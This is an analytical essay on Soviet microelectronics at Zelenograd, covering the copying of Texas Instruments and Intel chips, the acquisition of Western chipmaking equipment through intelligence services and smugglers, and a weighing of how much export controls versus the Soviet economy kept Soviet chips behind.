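# Soviet chip copying at Zelenograd and whether making chips at home defeats export controls

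## How the Soviet Union built Zelenograd and copied Western chips

In 1962 the Soviet government began turning Zelenograd, a city on the outskirts of Moscow, into the centre of its microelectronics industry. During the Cold War it was a closed city. Its engineers designed some chips and copied many others from American firms. They worked partly with machines that Soviet officials and hired traders had bought or smuggled from the West. Chris Miller told part of this story in *Chip War* (2022), and it has since become a standard example in arguments about American limits on chip sales to China.

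An integrated circuit, or chip, is a set of transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Manufacturers make nearly all chips by the planar process, which the American firm Fairchild Semiconductor developed at the end of the 1950s. Designers first draw the circuit as a series of flat patterns, one for each layer. Factory workers grow a layer of oxide on a silicon wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive film, and shine light through a mask that carries the first pattern, a step called lithography. They develop the film, etch away the oxide it no longer protects, and heat the wafer in a furnace so that traces of other elements soak into the bare silicon and change how it conducts. They repeat the cycle for each further pattern and finish with a layer of metal wiring. The process suits mass production because one wafer yields many nearly identical chips. Anyone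 with a microscope can see the pattern on a finished chip, but the furnace temperatures, the purity of the chemicals and the order of the steps are much harder to recover.

The United States and its allies tried to keep such technology from communist states through the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), which operated from 1949 to 1994 and agreed on the goods its members would restrict. A country under such controls can try to replace imported chips, machines and materials with its own, a policy called indigenization. Whether this defeats the controls depends on the country's goal, which may be enough chips for its armed forces (sufficiency), chips as good as the best abroad (parity), or enough good chips for its whole economy (volume). Success in one does not imply success in the others.

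### Shokin's plan and the decree of 1962

Alexander Shokin, head of the State Committee for Electronic Technology and later minister of the electronics industry, was the Soviet official behind Zelenograd. *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* is an insider account by Malashevich and Malashevich, one of whom worked for the Zelenograd chipmaker Angstrem and the other for the city's technical university. In their account, preparations began well before any decree. Shokin sent specialists to the United States in 1959 to study planar silicon technology. In 1960 the radar designer Andrei Kolosov published a short book on microelectronics and set up the country's first laboratory in the field. After a conference in Leningrad at the end of 1961, Kolosov and Shokin agreed that the country needed a single centre where research institutes would stand beside their own pilot factories.

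They found a site at Kryukovo, a railway station near Moscow, where builders had been putting up a satellite town for light industry since 1958. Housing was under way, but the town had almost no workplaces. A project of this size still needed Nikita Khrushchev's consent. Early in 1962, Shokin showed him a small exhibition during a break in a meeting of the party's Presidium, and Khrushchev agreed to consider the idea. On 4 May 1962, Khrushchev was due in Leningrad for a meeting on shipbuilding, and Shokin arranged for him to stop first at SKB-2, a small design bureau whose staff had rehearsed the visit the day before. They showed him a compact control computer and a tiny radio receiver, and Shokin presented the draft decree. Khrushchev approved it in outline. The party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued the decree on 8 August 1962.

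The centre that followed was a cluster of institutes, most with a factory attached. Angstrem, at the Institute of Precision Technology, and Mikron, at the Institute of Molecular Electronics, made chips. By 1966 Elion was making twenty types of production and measuring equipment and Elma was making fifteen special materials, so Soviet planners were trying to build a domestic supply chain as well as domestic chips. By early 1971, 12,800 people worked at the centre. Zelenograd was to develop products, and factories in Minsk, Kiev, Voronezh, Riga and other cities were to mass-produce them.

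Alfred Sarant, an American engineer who lived in the Soviet Union as Filipp Staros, headed SKB-2. He and fellow engineer Joel Barr, who became Joseph Berg, had belonged to the Rosenberg spy ring and fled the United States around 1950. Miller treats the pair as founders of Zelenograd. Stephen Bryen makes the claim more strongly in a 2022 Asia Times article, writing that Sarant and Barr proposed the centre, Khrushchev took up their proposal, and Barr led the drive to build integrated circuits.

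Malashevich and Malashevich reject this. They point out that Sarant stopped working as an electrical engineer in 1946, before anyone had made a transistor, and left America eight years before the first chip, so he can hardly have brought the technology with him. In their account, Shokin used SKB-2 as a showcase because it was in Leningrad, it had something impressive to show, and Khrushchev already liked Staros. Staros, who had wanted the top post, became the centre's deputy director for science in 1963 but hardly ever appeared there. Shokin's side removed him in 1964. One former institute director said the two Americans had no technical influence.

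That last verdict goes too far even on the Malasheviches' own evidence. Another director, I. N. Bukreev, recalled that SKB-2 trained his specialists and in 1963 gave his institute four machines for depositing thin films, the first in the country. Without them, he said, the institute would have lost two or three years. Staros also spoke at the 1961 conference and visited the site before the decree. The Malasheviches' witnesses were the men who ran Zelenograd after Staros lost out, and they had no reason to be generous to him. Still, Kolosov's book, the conference and Shokin's exhibition all came before Khrushchev's visit, so the idea is unlikely to have started at SKB-2. The Americans helped win support for the project and gave some of its institutes an early start.

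### One copy, step by step

Miller also describes how Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor specialist, came back from a year of study in Pennsylvania with an SN-51, one of the first chips Texas Instruments sold. Shokin put it under a microscope and ordered Malin and his colleagues to copy it "one-for-one" within three months.

*Зеленоград* (Malashevich, 2024) reprints Malin's recollection of the meeting. Malin laughed when he heard the deadline. Shokin asked whether he had lost the habit of the Soviet pace in America, made him chief designer, and told him to report every month. After some thought, Shokin asked how long the job would really take, and the engineers said three years.

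Texas Instruments had started the series with six types, the SN510 to SN515, which were simple logic circuits and a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single bit. Early examples cost more than $400 apiece. Copying the chip itself was fairly quick. According to CPU Shack's *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits*, the engineers unsealed the package and removed the cover, traced the pattern of transistors and resistors, examined the structure of each region under a microscope, and made working drawings from the results.

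The team then had to work out how to manufacture the chips, having seen only the finished product. The planar process involved more than 300 operations, and the team concluded that it would have to master all of them from scratch. That probably overstates it a little, since Malin's institute had been developing planar silicon transistors since 1959. About 250 people worked on the problem, some in Malin's department and some in a workshop that the institute set up for the purpose. Most of the effort went into lithography fine enough for the pattern. Other staff built automatic equipment for washing the wafers, coating them with light-sensitive film and oxidizing them on a conveyor.

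Setting up pilot production took from 1962 to 1965, so Malin's figure of three years was about right. Serial production took longer, and the sources disagree about when it began. Malin remembered a factory at Fryazino, a town near Moscow, reaching serial output in 1967, with military inspectors accepting the product. According to CPU Shack, the factory was only preparing for production in 1967 and did not really start producing until 1969. Malin may be referring to the first accepted batch and CPU Shack to regular output. Texas Instruments began serial production in 1962, so Soviet working samples were three years behind and factory output five to seven. In *Начала микроэлектроники*, Malashevich (2023), a historian inclined to defend the Soviet record, also concedes an initial lag of three years in planar chips.

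The Soviet version, the 110 series, diverged from the American original. Texas Instruments later added ten more types to its range, and Soviet engineers copied only three of them. Eleven chips in the 110 series had no American counterpart, but they were modest variations, mostly gates with different numbers of inputs. By 1970 several Soviet factories had mastered a newer and more useful family of logic chips, yet Fryazino kept making the 110 series until 1991.

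All of this happened outside Zelenograd. Malin's institute, NII-35 (later called Pulsar), was in Moscow, and the serial factory was in Fryazino. In 1965 Mikron, in Zelenograd, began to release its first semiconductor chip, the Irtysh, which A. P. Golubev had designed at the Institute of Molecular Electronics. According to Malashevich and Malashevich, Mikron made it with the planar technology that Pulsar had created. Zelenograd therefore received from Texas, through Pulsar, a process for making chips, which Golubev could use for a circuit of his own.

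Sources disagree on when Malin returned. Miller places it in the spring or summer of 1962, around the time Khrushchev declared support for Zelenograd. Malashevich and Malashevich say Malin was already heading a new microelectronics department at NII-35 by the end of 1961. The 2024 account says Malin and several colleagues were in the United States during 1961 and 1962 and brought back six chips, which they showed to Shokin in the autumn of 1962. Texas Instruments announced the series in October 1961 and started serial production in 1962, according to *Первые интегральные схемы* (Malashevich 2008), so nobody could easily have brought a sample home before 1962. The six chips also match the six types then on sale. Autumn 1962 is the best date for the meeting with Shokin. It remains unexplained how Malin came to run a Moscow department while studying in Pennsylvania. The institute may have appointed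 him in his absence, or one of the dates may be wrong.

Before the Soviet Union copied the SN51, a factory in Riga was already making a Soviet chip, the R12-2, a germanium logic circuit that did not use the planar process. In 2008 Malashevich credited its design to Yuri Osokin of the Riga factory and dated the first samples to the autumn of 1962. By 2024 he had new testimony, and he credited the invention to Lev Reimerov of a Leningrad radio institute and dated the first samples to 1960. The chip was a technical dead end because silicon tolerates more heat than germanium and grows its own protective oxide, but the Riga factory still made 4.1 million units in 1985. When Osokin asked in 1989 to stop making the chip, by then nearly thirty years old, a senior defence official refused, saying that the aircraft that carried it flew reliably.

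### The Intel 8080 and the 1801

Soviet engineers kept copying after chips had grown from a handful of transistors to thousands. Intel introduced the 8080, an 8-bit microprocessor, in 1974. The first known Soviet machine with a copy of it, the SM-1800 computer, was in use by 1979, about five years later. The copy's later form was labelled KR580IK80A, and American analysts noticed that the name included Intel's part number, 8080A. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), the public report from the Office of the Secretary of Defense that gives this example, traced most Soviet chips to a Western original. It also identified the Soviet 133 and 155 series as direct copies of a Texas Instruments logic family, used in Soviet strategic and tactical weapons from the mid-1970s onwards. The report expected copying to become harder, because engineers copying a denser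 chip would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together, and master a more complicated manufacturing process.

Some designers at Zelenograd did not want to copy Western chips. In the first half of the 1970s the centre developed Elektronika NC, a family of small computers and processors with its own architecture, which Malashevich (2011) describes in *The Microprocessors, Mini- and Micro-computers with Architecture “Electronics NC” in Zelenograd*. In 1979 the Institute of Precision Technology put this architecture on a single chip, the K1801VE1, which combined a 16-bit processor with memory and supporting circuits. A state commission concluded at the time that it had no foreign equivalent. But the commission was judging its own country's industry, and Intel had released a 16-bit processor, the 8086, the year before, though the 8086 needed separate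 chips for its memory and much else. Even so, the K1801VE1 was original work close to the front of the field.

The architecture did not last long. Its designers had belonged to a computing centre in Zelenograd that lost a contest within the ministry and was broken up in 1976. The ministry then settled on compatibility with the PDP-11, a popular American minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation, and engineers rewrote the 1801's internal code to match. The K1801VM1 of 1982 was a Soviet design that ran American instructions, so it could run software written for American machines. It and its successors went into home computers, machine tools and military equipment. Bryen writes more bluntly that Zelenograd engineers pressed for a home design and their superiors told them to drop it and copy a "Texas chip". The 1801 suggests that the choice was often less stark, because a ministry could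 adopt a foreign standard and still have its own engineers design the chip.

### Shopping lists and smuggled machines

An engineer can copy a chip from a sample, but a factory needs dozens of furnaces, lithography machines and testers. Much of what outsiders know about how Soviet factories got them comes from the same 1985 report, which names no author and gives no source for its figures from inside the Soviet bureaucracy. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at who wrote it in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (Gates, 1985), telling his correspondent that he might find the style familiar. The most likely source for many of the figures is Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who passed some 4,000 Soviet documents to French counterintelligence in 1981 and 1982 under the code name Farewell.

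Vetrov worked in Directorate T, the part of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm that collected science and technology. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the directorate had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad, mostly people with scientific training who posed as science attachés or trade officials. Military intelligence, the GRU, also collected science and technology, and for several weapons ministries it met more requests than the KGB did.

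The requests came from the Military Industrial Commission, or VPK, which coordinated all Soviet weapons development. Design bureaus in twelve industries told the commission which Western documents and machines they wanted. It approved the requests, gave each a priority code and a maximum price, and distributed them among the collecting agencies. One request from the late 1970s was for components and programming devices for the memory of a cruise missile's computer, with the highest priority and a limit of 170,000 rubles. Another was for an American tester for memory chips. The agencies obtained the tester and Soviet engineers copied its design, which saved them several hundred man-years of work by the American estimate. In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and the agencies met about a third of them. About 90 percent of the documents they obtained were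 unclassified.

The VPK programme mostly sought single items to study. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran a separate trade diversion programme, which sought machines in quantity to put straight into production. In one year of the early 1970s it illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers for growing the silicon that is sliced into wafers, 99 diffusion furnaces, 10 mask aligners for lithography and three chip testers. The next year it acquired 24 more pullers and 64 more furnaces, and began to acquire rarer machines, such as pattern generators for making masks. The compilers suspected, without documenting a case, that whole design and production lines "may have been" acquired in single operations. They were more confident that the ministry had obtained a complete set of machines for making printed circuit boards, the boards on which chips sit, and that Soviet industry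 had copied it for eleven production lines.

Private traders did much of the smuggling. A trader would set up a front company, buy a machine under an export licence that gave a false destination, and ship it through several countries. He would sign the real contract in Moscow, beyond the reach of Western police. American officials counted more than 300 firms in over 30 countries in this business. The best-known trader, the West German Richard Mueller, at one time had more than 75 firms. He delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars between 1978 and 1983, until Swedish and West German authorities seized much of a shipment of seven American VAX computers, which Soviet engineers could have used to design chips.

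Later writers usually say that the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. Some of these machines were legal purchases, since the original wording covers "controlled and uncontrolled" equipment, but later writers often describe them all as smuggled. Before 1980 the Soviet Union also bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon that no export control then covered.

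Malashevich and Malashevich describe a much smaller flow into Zelenograd. They acknowledge that the special services got some equipment, documents and materials around CoCom, but only in "scanty quantities", enough to examine. Soviet engineers then had to develop and reproduce everything themselves, and they could not make exact copies because their materials and machines differed. The Pentagon published its figures to win support for tighter controls, while the Malasheviches were defending the work of their own city. The two accounts are also closer than they seem, because 2,500 machines over a decade had to serve factories all over the country, so a single institute could well have received only a sample.

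## How far behind Soviet chips were, and whether copying was the cause

The SN51 copy reached Soviet factories years after the American original. In *Chip War*, Miller argues that the decision to copy condemned the whole Soviet chip industry to stay behind. Testing that claim requires examining the logic of copying and the size of the lag. Estimates of the lag range from nothing to twelve years, largely because they are based on different comparisons.

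### Miller's argument

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Fairchild and later of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of transistors on the most economical chip was doubling every year, as Miller explains in EconoFact's *Are Semiconductors the New Oil* (2022). The pace later settled at a doubling about every two years, which engineers call Moore's law. When chips improve this fast, any delay is a serious disadvantage, and copying always involves delay because someone has to obtain the chip, trace it and learn to make it. Having a sample does little to shorten the last step. The United States also had a huge civilian market that paid for large factories and further research, while Zelenograd worked mainly for the Soviet armed forces. In Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, Miller concludes that Soviet engineers succeeded in copying, but "copying left them behind the curve".

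If the number of transistors on the best chip doubles every T years and a copy comes out D years late, the best chip by then has 2^(D/T) times as many transistors as the copy. With a doubling every two years, a five-year delay means a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7. A three-year delay gives 2.8 and a seven-year delay gives 11.3.

The formula doesn't depend on the date, so a copier with a constant delay stays the same number of years behind the leader, and behind by the same ratio. The absolute difference in transistor counts does grow. If the leader's chip has 10,000 transistors and the copier's has about 1,800, then ten years later the figures are 320,000 and about 57,000, but the copier is still five years behind. A country that only copies can therefore never be closer to the leader than the time it takes to make a copy.

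The lag itself lengthens only if something else goes wrong. Each copy may take longer than the last because chips have become more complicated, which is why the Office of the Secretary of Defense expected the gap to widen. Engineers who only copy may lose the ability to design. Many Soviet officials feared this by the mid-1980s, according to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), a report on a conference of outside experts. Factories may also fall behind the laboratories and fail to produce good chips in quantity, even when the laboratories have made good samples.

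### What the estimates compare

The shortest estimates of the lag come from Zelenograd. Malashevich and Malashevich write that between 1964 and 1980 it was zero to three years behind the best foreign chips, depending on the type, and sometimes ahead. Their main evidence is dynamic memory, which holds a computer's working data. Intel released a 4K chip, which stores about 4,000 bits, in 1974, and Angstrem followed in 1975. Intel's 16K chip came out in 1977 and Angstrem's at the beginning of 1978. In 1979, they write, both firms released 64K chips at practically the same time.

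They also write that K. A. Valiev, director of the Institute of Molecular Electronics, visited Motorola in the early 1970s with samples of the Soviet series 500, logic chips with the same layout as Motorola's MC10000 series. By their account, Motorola's experts tested the samples and conceded that the Soviet chips were faster. The story comes only from the Soviet side, but it could be true, since a good manufacturing process can make a copied layout run faster.

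These are dates of first release by a development centre, and one of the two men who give them worked at Angstrem. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), then secret, compares when customers first received equivalent civilian products, which is closer to a measure of ordinary supply. On that basis, the Soviet Union was four to six years behind in microprocessors and three to five in random-access memory. The CIA thought that accounting for quantity and quality would add at least several more years.

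For nine microprocessors, the CIA named the American original and estimated the delay:

| American original | Soviet copy | First known Soviet date | Delay in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel 3002 | K589 | 1977 | 3 |
| Intel 8080A | K580 | 1978 | 5 |
| General Instrument CP-1600 | K581 | 1979 | 4 |
| Texas Instruments SBP-0400 | K582 | 1979 | 4 |
| AMD 2901 | K1804 | 1981 | 6 |
| Motorola 10800 | K1800 | 1982 | 7 |
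| Intel 8086 | K1810 | 1983 | 6 |
| Intel 8085 | designation unknown | 1983 | 7 |
| Intel 8088 | designation unknown | 1983 | 4 |

The four copies from the 1970s took four years on average, and the five later ones took six. Part of this increase comes from grouping the chips by the date of the copy. Intel released the first microprocessor in 1971, so a copy from 1977 could be at most six years late, while one from 1983 could be twelve years late. If the chips are grouped by the date of the American original, the rise is smaller, from 4.8 years for those of 1973 to 1975 to 5.7 for the later ones. This grouping can understate the rise, because a copy of a 1979 chip could not yet have been very late when the CIA wrote. Copying probably did become slower, perhaps by a year or two, but nine chips are too few to be sure.

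The Soviet and American dates for Soviet memory chips can be reconciled for the 16K chip but conflict for the 64K. Angstrem released its 16K chip at the beginning of 1978, and the CIA reported adequate supplies of acceptable quality in mid-1980. If both are right, the Soviet lag on this chip was less than a year for the first release and about three years for regular supply. The Malasheviches say the 64K chip was on the market in 1979, whereas the CIA thought the Soviet Union "probably" had it in sample production by the early 1980s. Foreign analysts could easily have missed a first batch, but they would hardly have missed a chip that Soviet computer makers could order freely. When the CIA wrote, American and Japanese firms were already producing the next size, 256K, and the agency expected none from Soviet production lines until the late 1980s.

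Malashevich and Malashevich concede that Soviet production volume was far below the foreign level, and they begin their explanation of the decline there. New mass-production factories were very expensive, and the state did not build enough of them, so Zelenograd's pilot plants had to take on batch production. Filling orders left these plants little room to try out new materials, processes and machines. By about 1980, the Malasheviches write, the lag had begun to grow. This kind of cause fits the arithmetic, and it would have affected chips of purely Soviet design just as much.

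Other American estimates suggest the gap was closing. In 1983 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviet Union had probably been 10 to 12 years behind in microelectronics in the mid-1970s and was now "perhaps only three to five" behind (National Intelligence Council, *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, 1984). In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense published similar figures, with the gap falling from 10–12 years to 4–6. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study of CoCom and its lessons for controls on China, cites the same fall alongside Miller's view that copying condemned the Soviet Union to backwardness.

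If the figures are right, the Soviet Union halved its lag in ten years while taking all it could from abroad, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that copying kept it behind. However, the Pentagon gave most of the credit to the Western machines in Soviet factories, and a furnace or a mask aligner gives a factory manufacturing ability that a stolen chip does not.

The starting figure is also doubtful. A lag of ten to twelve years in 1975 would put Soviet technology at the level of 1963 to 1965, when Malin's team was still setting up its pilot line for the SN51 copy. Yet Angstrem released a 4K memory chip in 1975, and by 1977 Soviet industry had copied a processor only three years old. The difference may arise because the estimate concerned technology ready for use in new weapons, and Soviet copies of a mid-1960s Texas Instruments logic family went into weapons from about 1975. If the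 later figure rests more on new products, part of the narrowing comes from a change in what was measured. The public figures probably drew on the same intelligence as the secret ones, so they add little confirmation.

The gap probably still narrowed somewhat, given how many machines arrived. The National Intelligence Council credited Western technology with much of the Soviet advance, but also warned that heavy borrowing would reinforce Soviet inferiority. Both judgements can be true, because borrowing can bring a country from ten years behind to five and then keep it there.

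### From sample to factory

Good evidence supports Miller's premise that having a sample chip is not enough to learn how to manufacture it. The CIA identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor and found that most used a "bit-slice" design, in which several chips each handle a few bits of every number. Western and Japanese firms never used this design with one common family of manufacturing processes, because one complex chip is cheaper, smaller and more reliable than several simple ones. The CIA attributed the Soviet choice to factories' trouble making the complex chip.

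Even a complete imported factory could fall far short of its planned output. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union bought a Japanese plant for plated-wire memory, an older technology that stores bits in a magnetic film on fine wires. The contract included enough documentation to build duplicates. The Japanese supplier handed over the plant, in Yerevan, in December 1976, and stopped making plated-wire memory itself that same year. The plant was rated at 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than a twentieth of the rated output for that period. The machines worked, but production fell short because Soviet metals were of poor quality.

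The Yerevan case supports Miller's point about moving targets, but it also shows that better copying would not have been enough. The buyers had the design, the machines and the instructions, but lacked a supplier of good metal.

### Learning curves and military chips

In a review of *Chip War*, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2024) objects that Miller blames the copying policy on the poor judgement of one powerful official. Private chip firms often tried something similar, letting a rival pay for the costly research and then hoping to sell a cheaper version, and most of them did badly. Flamm thinks Miller has left out the main economic reason why followers struggle, the learning curve. A producer's unit cost tends to fall as its cumulative output grows, so early entrants, which have made more chips, make each one more cheaply.

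The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1994 that makers of memory chips cut their unit cost by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. The CIA estimated that companies in the non-communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and it suspected, on fragmentary information, that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. If microprocessor costs fell at the rate Irwin and Klenow found, and cumulative output differed by the same ratio, a hundredfold difference (about 6.6 doublings) would make the large producer's unit cost less than a quarter of the small producer's (0.8^6.6 ≈ 0.23). A thousandfold difference (about ten doublings) would make it about a ninth. The true disadvantage was probably smaller, because many firms shared the Western output and each learned mostly from its own production.

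Large American manufacturers told the CIA that they had quickly learned from high-volume manufacturing which steps in the process spoiled the most chips, and that much of their progress in production came from this. Soviet factories with short runs took longer to find their faults.

Flamm presents the learning curve as a gap in Miller's account, but it supports Miller's conclusion that followers stay behind. It changes the cause from copying to low volume, since a Soviet factory making a wholly original chip in the same small numbers would have faced the same high costs. The learning curve also makes Miller's premise about civilian customers more important. According to the CIA's conference report, military uses accounted for only about 7 percent of Western chip production by value and 3 percent by volume in the mid-1980s. An industry that relied mainly on military orders was missing most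 of the output from which its rivals learned.

Flamm also argues that the Soviet lag may be less clear-cut than Miller suggests, because the CIA compared chips on sale rather than laboratory models or military prototypes, which a country can make in small numbers. The 1985 assessment did compare chips on sale, although the CIA believed this civilian evidence was a fair guide to military computers too. The joint estimate of 1983 covered military technology, and its estimated lag of three to five years was only about a year shorter than the 1985 figure. In 1985 the CIA still had no information that any particular Soviet weapon contained a Soviet microprocessor.

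Flamm's best example on the other side is a set of Soviet bugs hidden in American typewriters. In 1983 a friendly government warned the United States that it had found a sophisticated Soviet bug in equipment at one of its own embassies. In 1984 the National Security Agency (NSA) replaced about ten tons of equipment at the American embassy in Moscow and took the old machines home to search. It found bugs in 16 IBM typewriters from Moscow and Leningrad, which had been in use between 1976 and 1984. The bugs recorded what was typed and sent it out by radio. According to Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher machines, they contained state-of-the-art integrated circuits and fitted inside a hollow support bracket. Maneki (2012), in *Learning from the Enemy*, the NSA's history of the affair, writes that making the parts of the bug found at the friendly government's embassy had required "a massive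 and modern infrastructure".

The bugs left the NSA with more respect for Soviet microelectronics than the CIA had. They are good evidence that the best Soviet chips were close to the best Western ones, as the Malasheviches also maintain. But they are little evidence of what an ordinary computer factory could order, because 16 typewriters need very few chips, and a pilot line can supply those by picking the best from many wafers.

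### Copiers that caught up

Japanese and South Korean firms also began with American technology. NEC of Japan licensed Fairchild's planar process in the early 1960s, and Samsung of South Korea licensed the design of its first 64K memory chip from Micron in 1983. American firms dominated the market for integrated circuits in the early 1970s. By the CIA's conference in November 1986, their share of sales outside the communist world was 39 percent, while Japan's was 42 percent and rising quickly. South Korea and Taiwan had joined Japan among the leading producers by the end of the century, as Squatrito notes in another review of *Chip War*.

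Copying does not by itself keep a country behind. Flamm is right that many followers failed, but if copying made a permanent lag unavoidable, these firms could not have caught up. They had advantages that Soviet factories lacked. A willing licensor can explain the process as well as the design. Japanese and Korean firms could openly buy machines, service, spare parts and pure materials, and selling to the whole world gave them volume. Timing helped too. Irwin and Klenow found that little of what a firm learned on one generation of memory chip carried over to the next, so a newcomer with enough money could enter at the start of a new generation without a crippling disadvantage. Once these firms could manufacture as well as the leaders, they had little reason to go on copying.

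"Generations behind" is a fair description of the chips Soviet industry could obtain in quantity in the mid-1980s. The experts at the CIA's conference put Soviet microelectronics "at least two generations (approximately five years)" behind the United States and Japan. Each generation of memory chips held four times as much as the last, so two generations meant a factor of sixteen, well above the 5.7 that doubling every two years would give over five years. But "generations behind" is wrong for the best chips that Zelenograd released in the 1970s, which were within one generation of Intel's, and it does not account for the shortage of chips of every generation.

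Copying explains why the Soviet Union rarely led, and it probably accounts for part of the delay on each chip. Angstrem could make a 16K memory chip at the beginning of 1978, but supply was not adequate until the middle of 1980, and copying does not explain that gap. Soviet industry spent those two and a half years turning a working chip into a dependable product, which it would have had to do no matter who designed the chip.

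## Whether export controls or the Soviet economy did more damage

Angstrem's engineers had a working 16K memory chip more than two years before Soviet computer makers could get enough of the chips. Export controls could explain part of that delay, because they kept good machines, materials and spare parts out of Soviet factories. The Soviet economy could also have contributed, because it gave factory managers little reason to take on a difficult new product. Writers mostly accept that both did some harm, but they disagree about which did more.

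### The case against the Soviet economy

In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a Hoover History Lab paper, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) note that the United States relaxed its controls on the Soviet Union in 1969 and tightened them again ten years later, yet the gap in advanced technology never closed. They conclude that the main causes were internal: Soviet industry depended on foreign technology, absorbed it badly and had a stagnant research system. They accept that a short, accurate list of controlled goods could keep the most sensitive technology out of Soviet hands, but think a longer list would have added little because Soviet industry could not make good use of the rest.

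Lind and Mastanduno write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that the Soviet Union bought, smuggled or stole much of the technology it wanted, but could not absorb it or spread it through the economy. At one chemical plant, Soviet managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three counterclockwise turns. Merton describes a similar problem with office equipment in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey, years after the sale, found many unused and 85 percent of design offices still copying drawings by hand. Western firms sold these goods openly, so an embargo cannot explain these problems.

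The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) describes the incentives behind such behaviour. Each year a ministry told a factory how much to produce, usually more than it had made the year before, and bonuses depended on meeting monthly quotas on time. A manager who stopped a line to install a new process risked missing the quota. If the new process worked very well, the ministry could set a higher quota the next year. Customers had to take what they were given, so a better product brought the factory little benefit.

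A Soviet plant could lose money and staff by innovating, as a machine tool plant in Ivanovo did. In the early 1970s its manager decided to make tools that ran from recorded instructions, without waiting for the ministry's full approval. The plant became the most advanced of its kind in the country. But the electronics cost far more than its budget allowed, and in the late 1970s it lost 2 million rubles in incentive funds. Its engineers and technicians lost 1,800 rubles each in bonuses, and half the staff left.

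Factories also had little power over their suppliers. The annual plan chose the suppliers, and deliveries were often late or of poor quality. Managers could complain up through the bureaucracy or trade personal favours, but they could not buy elsewhere. This was especially damaging in chipmaking, which needs very pure chemicals, good metals and precise machines all at once.

Secrecy made coordination even harder. The CIA found in 1985 that Soviet institutes duplicated one another's work because they were unaware of it, and that design institutes sometimes produced computers that factories had to redesign before production. Buying was also disorganized, and Soviet buyers often outbid one another. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Soviet archives show a truck factory, military plants, the state travel agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing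 the same IBM computer.

Much of this evidence comes from civilian industry, and military industry did better. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, found that Soviet military sectors, which were already skilled, learned well from foreign technology. The poor record was in the lagging sectors, where most of the imports went. In one military case in the early 1980s, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg broke CoCom's rules by supplying computer-controlled milling equipment, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Zelenograd also worked mainly for the armed forces, so the unused photocopiers are weak evidence of what its engineers could have done with better machines.

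### The case for the controls

The economist Philip Hanson judged in 1981 that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped delay their development. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the Pentagon, estimated the American lead at about two to five years and credited part of it to the controls on electronics. Lind and Mastanduno report both judgements, although they favour the economic explanation. Hanson's judgement carries more weight because he also documented how badly Soviet industry absorbed imports. Mountain was assessing his own programme, and his estimate does not show how much of the lead was due to the controls.

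Galeev and Sastry write of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but they also describe how badly it leaked and later concede that its results may have been mixed. The Soviet Union did stay behind, but it would have done so whether export controls or its own economy did more damage.

Malashevich and Malashevich, writing as insiders, say that CoCom kept out measuring instruments, materials and precision machines as well as chips. Soviet engineers therefore had to remake everything at home, while Western and Japanese firms could draw on one another's work. The Malasheviches had reason to blame other countries, yet they attribute the decline around 1980 largely to the lack of mass-production factories.

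The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought that export controls and other Western security measures were having an effect, because about two-thirds of the requests on the Soviet shopping lists went unmet each year. However, the unmet requests stayed open. If each had a one-in-three chance of success every year, Soviet agencies would meet about 70 percent of them within three years (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70). On that assumption, the controls delayed acquisitions more often than they prevented them, though a delay of two or three years matters a great deal in chipmaking.

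Soviet diplomats lobbied hard against the controls, and Merton considers this perhaps the best indirect evidence that the controls worked. The lobbying shows that Soviet leaders thought the controls did damage, but not how much they did. Merton also cites a 1986 report in which the CIA described controls as only "possibly" a factor in the semiconductor gap and put more blame on Soviet production and management. According to the same report, imports of Western technology had narrowed the gap. If imports helped that much, the controls were important unless they blocked few of the imports that mattered.

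### What the loosening of 1969 covered

The argument from timing works only if the looser export rules covered chipmaking equipment. If they did not, Soviet chip factories were under embargo the whole time, and the fact that the gap persisted cannot show how they would have done without one.

The best evidence comes from the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), which reported two years after the loosening that CoCom and American policy had "so far denied the USSR access" to the technology for mass-producing integrated circuits. The Soviets had repeatedly tried to buy complete chip plants from Western firms. The smuggling of the early 1970s fits this account, since Soviet traders would have had little reason to divert furnaces and crystal pullers by the dozen if licences for them had been easy to get.

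Other evidence suggests that the embargo had large gaps. In the 1970s CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions a year. Electronics-grade silicon was not controlled until about 1980, and a Japanese firm openly sold the Soviet Union the Yerevan plant for making an older kind of memory. Levin and colleagues also report that in 1978 the United States refused less than 5 percent of applications for licences to export to the Soviet Union. That figure is weak evidence, because firms seldom apply for a licence when they expect a refusal.

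The loosening therefore applied to some materials and older equipment, but probably not to modern chip production lines, at least up to 1971. It is still unclear how licensing officials treated chipmaking machines between 1972 and 1979.

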